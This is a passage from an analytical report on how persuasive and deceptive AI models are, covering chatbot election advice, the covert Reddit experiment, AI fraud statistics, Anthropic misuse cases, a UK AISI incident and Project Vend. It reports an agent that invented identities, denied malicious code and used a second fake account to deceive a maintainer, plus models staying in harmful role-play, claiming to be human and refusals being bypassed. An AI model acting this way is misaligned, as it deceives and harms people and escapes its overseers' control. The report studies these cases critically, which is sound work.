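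Two other choices favour the chatbot. The $53 figure counts everyone who sent at least one message, whereas the typical participant in the experiments sent four. Counting only people who sent at least two raises it to $73. The price of the advertisement comes from practitioners who had bought space during the 2024 election. Google's own figures would reduce the $100 to between $5 and $16.

The estimate is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method. Nobody measured votes either, so a "persuaded voter" is someone who changed their mind about a policy. The researchers' conclusion about scale is stronger. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, while Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States.

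Better models would make it cheaper to persuade voters through conversation. On the same question about college fees, the newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 raised support by 20 points, compared with 13 for the older ones. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, but recruiting people would be no easier.

### How many people accept the invitation

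The Meta advertisement offering $1 appeared to 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. A news feature in *Science* in August 2026 reported this as 73 out of 8,000, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature. Many of the other 99% probably scrolled past without reading the offer, as people do with most advertisements, so the figure does not show that they refused to discuss politics with an AI.

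People are more willing when they have a problem to solve. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues, a different team, ran a trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked appointments online, half of those seeing certain doctors received a link to a free medical chatbot and a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it.

| Invitation | Response | Take-up |
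|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 73 of 8,253 people | 0.9% |
| Texts from American campaigns | Over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts | About 1.2% |
| Link from a hospital before an appointment | Used before 998 of 5,828 visits | 17.1% |

More than four in five visits went ahead without the chatbot, even though the patients had symptoms to discuss and their appointments would last about nine minutes. Many of the patients were farmers, and the researchers expected them to have little experience of such tools, so take-up might be higher elsewhere. Younger patients, men and people with jobs used the chatbot more.

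The campaign figures in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* come from a single firm that worked on the 2026 midterm elections, and they count texts rather than people. If each voter received three texts, the share of voters who had a conversation would be about 3.5%. The chatbots used campaign-approved material, recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. One consultant told CBS that this use was still experimental. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

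These figures show how many people replied, not how many changed their vote. Voters who already support a campaign may also be more likely to answer its texts.

### Hidden accounts on Reddit

In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers avoided the problem of recruiting participants by running an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers had models write comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people.

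Nobody paid the users or told them about the experiment, so it was closer to ordinary persuasion than a survey is. But the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, and someone who posts the same opinion elsewhere may only want agreement.

The models made up identities to suit their arguments. Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor mentioned earlier, these included a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers might reasonably have given extra weight to someone's experience, and they had no way to check whether it was real.

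The researchers claimed in a preliminary abstract that their accounts substantially outperformed people. Linch puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test using the same kind of argument. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

However, the two tests measured different things. OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of the arguments, while the Reddit users reported whether they had changed their minds. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems is a poor guide to how many people it persuades. The gap could therefore be due to the different measures as much as the different settings.

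The comparison with ordinary users is also weak. People comment on Reddit for fun, often in a hurry, and most don't invent a life story to win an argument. The experiment had no group of people writing under the same conditions as the models. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to randomly assign posts to a model or a motivated person, with the same rules about lying for both.

After the experiment became public in April 2025, users protested and Reddit threatened legal action. The abstract disappeared from the internet, and the university said the findings would remain unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't check how the researchers chose posts or counted successes.

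Linch argues that the lack of consent makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate purposes won't follow ethics rules either. This is a good reason to take the deception seriously, but the experiment had no human group and its data are unpublished, so the 98th percentile figure is best treated as an unverified claim.

### People who start the conversation themselves

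Recruitment matters less if people already bring their questions to a chatbot. Some researchers expect this to remove the problem of reaching people, and Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Few American adults seem to use chatbots for election information. In October 2026, 8% told Pew that they had used one for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ*, an Arabic news report. In May, 15% of registered voters had said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the lower October figure doesn't show that people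 abandoned their plans.

People who ask chatbots about elections may want advice as well as facts. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Asharq Al-Awsat reports on a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. In the weeks before the election, 36% of them asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. The participants knew they were being studied, which may have led them to ask more about voting.

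When the Yale participants had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Without that information, only Grok recommended one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations.

Researchers at Princeton found far fewer recommendations. They sent fixed questions through people's own ChatGPT accounts, 160 before the election and 167 after. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the vote and 34 of 616 afterwards. The Princeton questions mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of childcare, whereas the Yale participants could explain their views over several turns. This may explain much of the difference, and suggests that audits based on single questions can miss advice that chatbots give in longer conversations.

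The Princeton researchers also compared answers with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and off. After the election, memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, a small shift that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A chatbot that leans towards each user's existing views would win over few voters, though it might make people surer of their choice. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users could come away more confident without having learned much.

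#### Who gains from the reach

Daily use of chatbots gives reach to the companies that run them, not to political campaigns. A campaign can't order ChatGPT to argue for its candidate, but it can try to change what the model finds. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver whose race chatbots didn't recognise. He arranged profiles on Ballotpedia, an election website, for himself and his opponents so that chatbots would list the race. This tactic costs very little and reaches people who have already asked about the race, but there is no evidence yet on how many votes it wins.

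A company could have far more influence, deliberately or not. Convovo, a design studio, asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US election races, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

Convovo used the interface for software developers and told the models not to hedge. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question, although the study's leader said that simple prompts could get round the refusals. The result shows which way the models lean when forced to choose, but not whether their ordinary answers lean as far or whether users follow them.

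### Influence without a persuader

The hospital trial is better evidence that a chatbot can influence decisions in everyday use, because it measured what happened after patients used the chatbot. The chatbot often raised subjects that patients had not mentioned, although nobody had asked it to change how doctors treated them. Patients brought up medication in 11.4% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed it in 58.9% of its replies. For diagnostic tests, the figures were 8.5% and 58.2%.

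Its advice also favoured tests over medication. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of general medication and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test.

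Treatment changed in the same direction. Among patients of the same doctors, access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Those averages include the many patients who never opened the link. If the link affected treatment only through use of the chatbot, the reduction in prescriptions was about 27 points (4.6 / 0.171) among visits where patients used it.

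This is a large effect, especially since the doctors never spoke to the chatbot. Patients brought its advice to their appointments, and prescribing fell mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views. Only a modest share of patients used the chatbot, but the effect was measurable across all patients offered access.

The trial is weak evidence that the chatbot outsmarted anyone. Patients had come for advice, and some may have avoided drugs they didn't need, since overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals. The trial also had no human adviser for comparison, and a cautious nurse on a telephone line might have had the same effect.

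Chatbots can also change what people do by getting practical details wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a non-profit tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voters' questions in October 2026 and found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could lead someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

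A voter who believed that answer could lose their vote without changing their mind. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the developers' interface. The non-profit replied that it had compared the two versions of Claude and found similar results.

### Why assessments differ

In an assessment published in October 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation, Linch rates current models between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. He accepts the experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found models more persuasive than experts, but he gives more weight, with moderate uncertainty, to his impression of what happens outside experiments.

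He and Simon largely agree about the evidence, but he defines persuasion more broadly, which affects his answer. His definition includes getting people's attention. By that definition, a model that few people listen to is a poor persuader, just as a salesperson who argues brilliantly but can't get a meeting is a poor salesperson. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle, so he can call models very good at persuasion and still doubt that they will make as much difference as some people claim.

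Others doubt that models can become much more persuasive, even when people do listen. Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, thinks people may already be near the limit of how far anyone can persuade them, according to Huxiu's summary of the *Science* feature. The models' lead over champion debaters suggests that the best human persuaders tested had not reached that limit, but it doesn't show how much further models could go. Brendan Nyhan pointed out that earlier communication technologies had caused similar alarm, most of it exaggerated. That is a reason to be cautious about predictions, though none of those technologies could answer a listener's objections.

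In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI models were superhuman persuaders, their influence should be apparent by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds no evidence of it and concludes that the models' success in studies has not carried over to the real world.

His argument depends on how likely people would be to notice an effect. Ballots are secret and conversations with chatbots are private, so a shift of a few tenths of a point would be almost impossible to detect in an election result. Campaigns were still experimenting with the technology in 2026, and a tool that few people use will have little effect however good it is. The absence of visible effects is good evidence that AI has not transformed elections, but weaker evidence about how persuasive a model would be if a campaign could get voters to talk to it. Fraud should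 be easier to detect, because victims lose money and some report it.

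## Fraud reports and agent incidents

Some fraud victims report their losses to the authorities, and AI companies sometimes catch criminals using their models. Their reports cover harms that no ethics board would allow in an experiment, such as people losing their savings to a scammer with a fake identity. These reports can establish that something happened at least once, but they usually can't show how often the same trick fails or whether a person would have done better.

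Suppose the police record 50 people who sent money after criminals used AI to clone a relative's voice. That number doesn't show how convincing the cloned voices were, because only the criminals know how many calls they made. Fifty victims from 100 calls would mean the voices were extremely convincing, while 50 from a million would mean hardly anyone fell for them. The records also leave out victims who never realise they were deceived, so the most successful deceptions may be the least likely to appear.

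### Losses reported to the FBI

Americans made just over a million complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) involved AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately in earlier years, so the figures don't show whether the problem is growing.

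The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This might suggest that AI makes scams about twice as effective, but the pattern is different within each type of fraud. The averages below come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts:

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
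|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | $39,900 | $20,700 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.)

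AI-related losses were larger than average for three of these types and smaller for the other two. The overall average is high partly because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The figure for business email compromise comes from just 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could account for the gap. Even a consistent gap would be weak evidence of better deception, because these averages leave out everyone who saw through the scam.

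Criminals used AI to deceive people by text, voice and video. They used it to write fake dating profiles, emails that seemed to come from a chief executive, and thousands of investment conversations that looked different to each target. They cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress, and victims of these scams reported losing just over $5 million, well under 1% of all reported AI-related losses. They made fake videos of celebrities and executives endorsing investment clubs. The FBI also describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice.

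People still do much of the work of fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud was the costliest type in 2025, with reported losses of $7.2 billion. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of it, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Some of these workers may use AI to write their messages, but the figures can't show how many.

#### How much AI fraud goes uncounted

Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, including $632 million in complaints counted as involving AI. The FBI takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, since people can rarely tell who or what wrote a text message. But the gap could also exist because most investment fraud used no AI. Some complaints may also have been counted by mistake, for example if a victim wrongly guessed that a model wrote a polished email.

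Much fraud is never reported. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, thinks the FBI's figures probably represent only a fraction of true losses. The Consumer Federation of America puts total losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the losses victims reported to the FBI, and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

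The $6.3 billion appears to add no new information about AI. The federation's total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and $893 million multiplied by 7.1 is $6.3 billion. The estimate therefore seems to assume that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do. If they report it less often, or don't know that AI was involved, the true figure is higher.

### Cheaper fraud and better deception

A model can help a fraudster by making each conversation more convincing or by making many more conversations possible. Suppose a gang contacts 1,000 people and fools ten of them, or 1%. If a model fools only 0.5% but contacts 20,000 people, it will fool 100. The number of victims rises tenfold even though the model is half as likely as the gang to fool each person. A rise in AI fraud would therefore not show that models deceive better than people do.

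Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the clearest recent example of fraud at scale. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The apps limited how much users could write and charged them to write more.

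Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A worker handling one message a minute, eight hours a day, without a day off, would get through 6,720, so the studio would have needed about 350 workers to do the same job.

The studio still needed real people, who made up about a quarter of the profiles. It paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They could do things that Claude's personas couldn't, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. Another model suggested three replies to each message these workers received, and they tapped one to send it. So a user might have a video call with a real woman and then receive messages that a model had written for her to send.

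This case is good evidence that AI lets fraudsters deceive more people for less money, but weaker evidence that Claude deceived each user better than a paid worker would have. Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent on either kind of profile, and not all of the 25,000 people who talked to a persona were fooled. The studio's system tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

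The studio also seems to have misled Claude. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving users for money. But in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

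In another case, a China-based group monitoring Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to plan a covert recruitment effort and write the messages in Syrian Arabic. Claude also translated the replies as they arrived and, playing an expert consultant, checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused several of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. The group did not speak Arabic, so Claude made its approaches far more convincing than they would otherwise have been, though a fluent speaker might have done as well or better.

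Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. It also sees only what people do with its own models, so a criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer would not appear in its report.

The evidence that AI makes fraud cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes deception more effective. This fits the phishing experiment in which an automated system's tailored emails did no better than those from human experts.

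### An agent that tried to deceive a programmer

In all of these cases, people chose to deceive and used a model to do it. In July 2026, a model tried to deceive people although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents could access the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

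In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent seems to have mistakenly believed that the project was part of the challenge. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied this and used a second fake account to back up the denial. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

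#### Willingness to deceive

The agent's only instruction was to solve the challenge, and it turned to deception to do so. This was not an accidental error like those found in summaries. *Incident Report*, a post on Willison's software blog (2026), reproduces part of AISI's technical report, in which the agent plans to time the second account's message so that it looks independent.

It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. AISI says its analysis gives a mixed picture, and that the agent may have believed, at least some of the time, that everything was part of a fictional test. If so, its lies are weaker evidence that it would be willing to deceive someone it believed was real, though the maintainer would have faced the same false identities either way.

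The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. AISI had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in this set-up. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, and AISI had not expected them to go so far.

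The figures don't show how often models deceive people. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but not all of those actions involved deceiving a person. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single persistent agent. AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That search could better show how common the behaviour is in testing, though not in ordinary use, where developers' filters are normally on.

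#### What the refusal shows

The agent failed to deceive the maintainer, but one failure is poor evidence of how often such attempts would fail. Even a trick that works nine times out of ten has a one in ten chance of failing on the first try. AISI believes that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier.

The maintainer was also harder to fool than most participants in persuasion experiments. Checking proposed changes is part of a maintainer's job, and the code was available to inspect. Unlike a private message, the proposed change was visible to other people, one of whom grew suspicious enough to test it on an isolated system.

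There was no human attacker for comparison. A skilled fraudster might have avoided suspicion, or might have given up on this maintainer and found a more careless one. Most of what is known also comes from AISI, the organisation whose test went wrong. AISI declined to give Scientific American an interview, but it plans to have METR carry out an independent review.

### A shop that customers could talk into losses

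In an experiment called Project Vend, people often fooled a model. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model had to choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers, who could message it on the company's chat system. Willison reports in *Project Vend* that the model's instructions were to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt.

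The shop lost money. Staff persuaded the model to sell goods well below cost, especially tungsten cubes. At one point, the model also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

#### What improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop did much better, and weekly losses became rare. The model found suppliers reliably and set sensible prices, and customers who dealt with it in good faith rarely caused it trouble.

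It is unclear how much of this was due to the newer models, because Anthropic also changed several other things. The model got better search tools and could now always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the model faced less pressure.

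Adding a manager probably did not help much. The manager was another copy of the same model, instructed to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager, which had many of the same weaknesses as the model it supervised.

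#### How people still fooled it

Customers could still trick the model if they set out to. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had backed "Big Dawg", and the model believed this without evidence. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it, and the model announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in.

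Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the shop in their newsroom, and the reporters found creative ways to get goods for free. This shows that people who don't build language models for a living could also exploit the model's weakness.

The model was deceived when it believed a false claim about a vote, but agreeing to a bad price doesn't require deception. A shopkeeper may knowingly sell at a loss to please a customer. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, some of the losses occurred because the model was too generous, not because customers outwitted it. A developer might be able to correct that without making the model more intelligent.

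The test also favoured the customers, because dozens of people could try one trick after another and lose nothing when a trick failed. No human shopkeeper faced the same customers. Most people would probably have refused to sell tungsten below cost, but a new employee might also have believed a colleague's claim about a vote.

These results show that being good at winning trust does little to protect a model from being tricked. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost money in the first phase, was also one of the two models used to play the false acquaintance that participants trusted more than a human partner after a week of texting. The results are from 2025, so they don't show how well the models of late 2026 would resist such tricks.

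## How to design a test that would settle the question

A test of whether AI can outsmart people needs to compare the two and measure a real outcome, such as a change in someone's views or choices. AI developers test their own models for persuasion, mainly to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. OpenAI compared its models with people, but measured only how persuasive their writing seemed. Google DeepMind measured whether its models changed people's views and choices, but its account of the tests mentions no human persuaders.

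### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* describes a test the company built in 2024 from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. OpenAI collected posts and human replies that had proved persuasive, then had models reply to the same posts. Evaluators rated the replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one.

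OpenAI treats this chance as a rough percentile. GPT-4o scored 78.1%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored up to 81.8%. The *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that when OpenAI repeated the test that December, a newer version of GPT-4o and the full o1 both scored between 80% and 90%. The *o3-mini System Card* reports a score in the same range for o3-mini. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%, and rated o1 and o3-mini a medium risk for persuasion. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

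Chen and colleagues object that ratings like these are a poor guide to how many people a message persuades, and one of OpenAI's scores supports this. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored 50.2%, level with human replies that OpenAI had picked because they were persuasive. GPT-3.5 may have been as good as the forum's successful users, but the evaluators may also have rewarded polish, or missed what made a human reply persuade the person it addressed. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

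### Why 78% and the 98th percentile are not comparable

Linch contrasts GPT-4o's 78% with the 98th percentile that the University of Zurich researchers claimed for their covert accounts on the same forum. Retraction Watch has a copy of the abstract they withdrew, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which explains where the higher figure comes from. The researchers tried three kinds of reply and counted how many earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view:

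| Replies | Models | Earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 17% | 98th | 96th |
| Tailored to the poster's inferred age, politics and so on | The same three | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| In the forum's style | GPT-4o, trained further on successful comments | 9% | 88th | 75th |

Linch attributes the 98th percentile to GPT-4o, but the replies that reached it came from a mixture of three models. The only replies from GPT-4o alone ranked much lower. The researchers also had the models write 16 drafts for each post, and an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament.

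The two percentiles also measure different things, because OpenAI compared single replies while the Zurich researchers compared the average success of whole accounts. Suppose that the quality of replies varies twice as much from one reply to the next as it does from one person to another. Someone who writes better than 98% of users would then beat a randomly chosen reply only about 75% of the time, because each person's replies vary so much. On that assumption, OpenAI's 78% and the Zurich 98th percentile could describe equally persuasive writers. To score 95%, OpenAI's mark for superhuman performance, someone would have to write better than all but about one user in two million, so that mark may be far harder to reach than it sounds.

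The human baselines also differ. OpenAI used replies that had proved persuasive, whereas the Zurich researchers used the previous year's comments from everyone who had posted at least 30. Regular users earned deltas for about 3% of comments across the forum, far less often than the models did. But the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because users later deleted them. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the models' measured success rate is too high.

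### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the abilities the company tracks because they could cause severe harm. An early version covered four risks, which were persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

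OpenAI argued that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria and that many of them need society-level solutions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes this argument and calls it "entirely unpersuasive". Later evidence supports OpenAI in one respect, because a change of opinion that mostly fades within ten months is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy. But money sent to a fraudster is usually gone for good, so whether persuasion meets the criteria depends on the outcome.

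Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The category remains in the framework after its April 2026 revision. The quoted wording doesn't specify how large a change is "substantial".

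The tests behind this threshold are closer to what is needed. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded each participant's views, then randomly assigned them to a model told to manipulate them, a model without that explicit instruction, or a baseline without AI. Afterwards they recorded each participant's views again and asked them to make a choice, such as how to invest in a simulated market or which dietary supplement they preferred.

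The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. A model that rarely tries but usually succeeds needs different safeguards from one that often tries and fails. Manipulation was least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. Google DeepMind also used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists harmful manipulation among the risks assessed.

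### Stating the claim in full

"AI can out-persuade people" is too vague to test. Researchers have to specify the model, the people it must beat, the task, the outcome and when they will measure it. For example, they could test whether Claude Opus 5.5, in text chats of up to 15 minutes, gets more British adults to start a monthly donation to a charity than professional fundraisers do, and whether more of the donations it secures are still running six months later.

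People may still disagree about whether this would count as outsmarting anyone, but they can agree on what would make the claim true. But the claim covers only one kind of decision. In Google DeepMind's studies, success in finance didn't predict success in health, so a convincing test would need several tasks, and the researchers would have to report the results for each one separately.

### Choosing the human opponents

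A good test would follow Hackenburg and colleagues in recruiting progressively stronger human opponents. It would compare the AI first with ordinary adults, then with people who do the job for a living, and finally with the most successful people the researchers can recruit. All of them would need preparation time and pay that depends on results. Debaters and canvassers have already taken part in such tests, so the most useful additions would be salespeople, negotiators and people the listener already trusts, such as their doctor.

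The human persuaders and the models also have to take part in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues learned this in August 2025, when a technical fault turned their campaign video against a higher minimum wage into a blank page. They instead used a result from one of their earlier studies, in which the video had moved 9.7% of viewers to its side. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, that figure fell to 5.9%. The models' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead over the video was 3.9 points without the adjustment and 7.7 points with it.

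Even with random assignment, a comparison can be biased if listeners leave one group more often than another. In two of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people talking to a human persuader were more likely to drop out before giving a final rating. If the least patient listeners left, those who remained may have been easier to persuade. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the models were still more persuasive. Anyone designing a new test should plan this check in advance.

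### Skill and practical advantage

Researchers need separate contests to test whether a model is more skilled than a person and whether it is more useful to a campaign. To compare skill, they have to give both sides the same time and number of words. To compare usefulness, they should let each side work as it normally would, with the model replying at full length and speed and the professional using prepared answers, notes and help from colleagues.

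These two comparisons can give different results. Coached debaters tied with models limited to human length and speed, but lost to unrestricted ones. The tie might reasonably matter more to someone interested in intelligence, while the loss should matter more to a campaign manager choosing between software and staff.

The practical comparison should also include professionals who use AI, because most campaigns won't have to choose between a model and a person working without one. If a canvasser with a model persuades more people than the model alone, the canvasser is still adding something.

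### Getting the best out of the model

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, and the cause isn't always obvious from the score. OpenAI's o1 refused to write political messages after its safety training, so the company tested a version from before that training. That version's score shows what someone could achieve by getting round the safeguards, whereas an ordinary user would get the refusals. OpenAI warns that its scores are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

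A test that gives every model the same prompt partly measures which model the prompt suits. The instruction to use facts and evidence, for example, helped Claude but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Extra training doesn't guarantee a more persuasive model. In the Zurich experiment, the version of GPT-4o trained on successful comments earned deltas about half as often as the models without that training.

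Researchers should therefore try several set-ups for each model in a pilot study, then test the best one on new listeners, because the best result in a pilot is partly luck. Suppose that 12 prompts are equally good and the researchers try each one on 200 listeners, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Each prompt's average rating will have a standard error of 25/√200, or about 1.8 points, and the highest of the 12 averages will typically be about 2.9 points too high, which is more than half of the models' lead over the debaters.

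The pilot should also include models with extra training, since such training greatly improved a small Llama model in the British experiments. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company in April 2025 for no longer requiring safety tests of models with such extra training.

### Costly actions, measured twice

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people switched sides, which average ratings don't show. Among listeners who had opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

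The main outcome should be an action that requires the listener to spend money, time or effort, rather than an answer on a screen. Examples are a donation from their own bank account or a vaccination that a clinic can confirm. Researchers should choose an action that some people take without persuasion and many don't. If hardly anyone would do it, both the model and the professional will fail, and the test can't show which is more persuasive.

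Researchers should then check again after several months, by asking the same questions about opinions or by finding out whether the person has cancelled the donation or come back for the second dose. In between, listeners should also hear from the other side, as voters do, because a persuader whose effect survives a reply has achieved more than one who spoke unopposed.

### Randomising the offer

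Most experiments take people who have already agreed to a conversation and randomise which of them talk to a model. To measure the effect outside the laboratory, researchers have to randomise who gets offered a conversation, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing people who accepted with people who declined would be misleading, because those who accept an invitation to discuss politics probably differ from those who ignore it.

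The result depends on take-up, which is the share of people offered a conversation who have one:

effect per person offered = take-up × effect among those who talk

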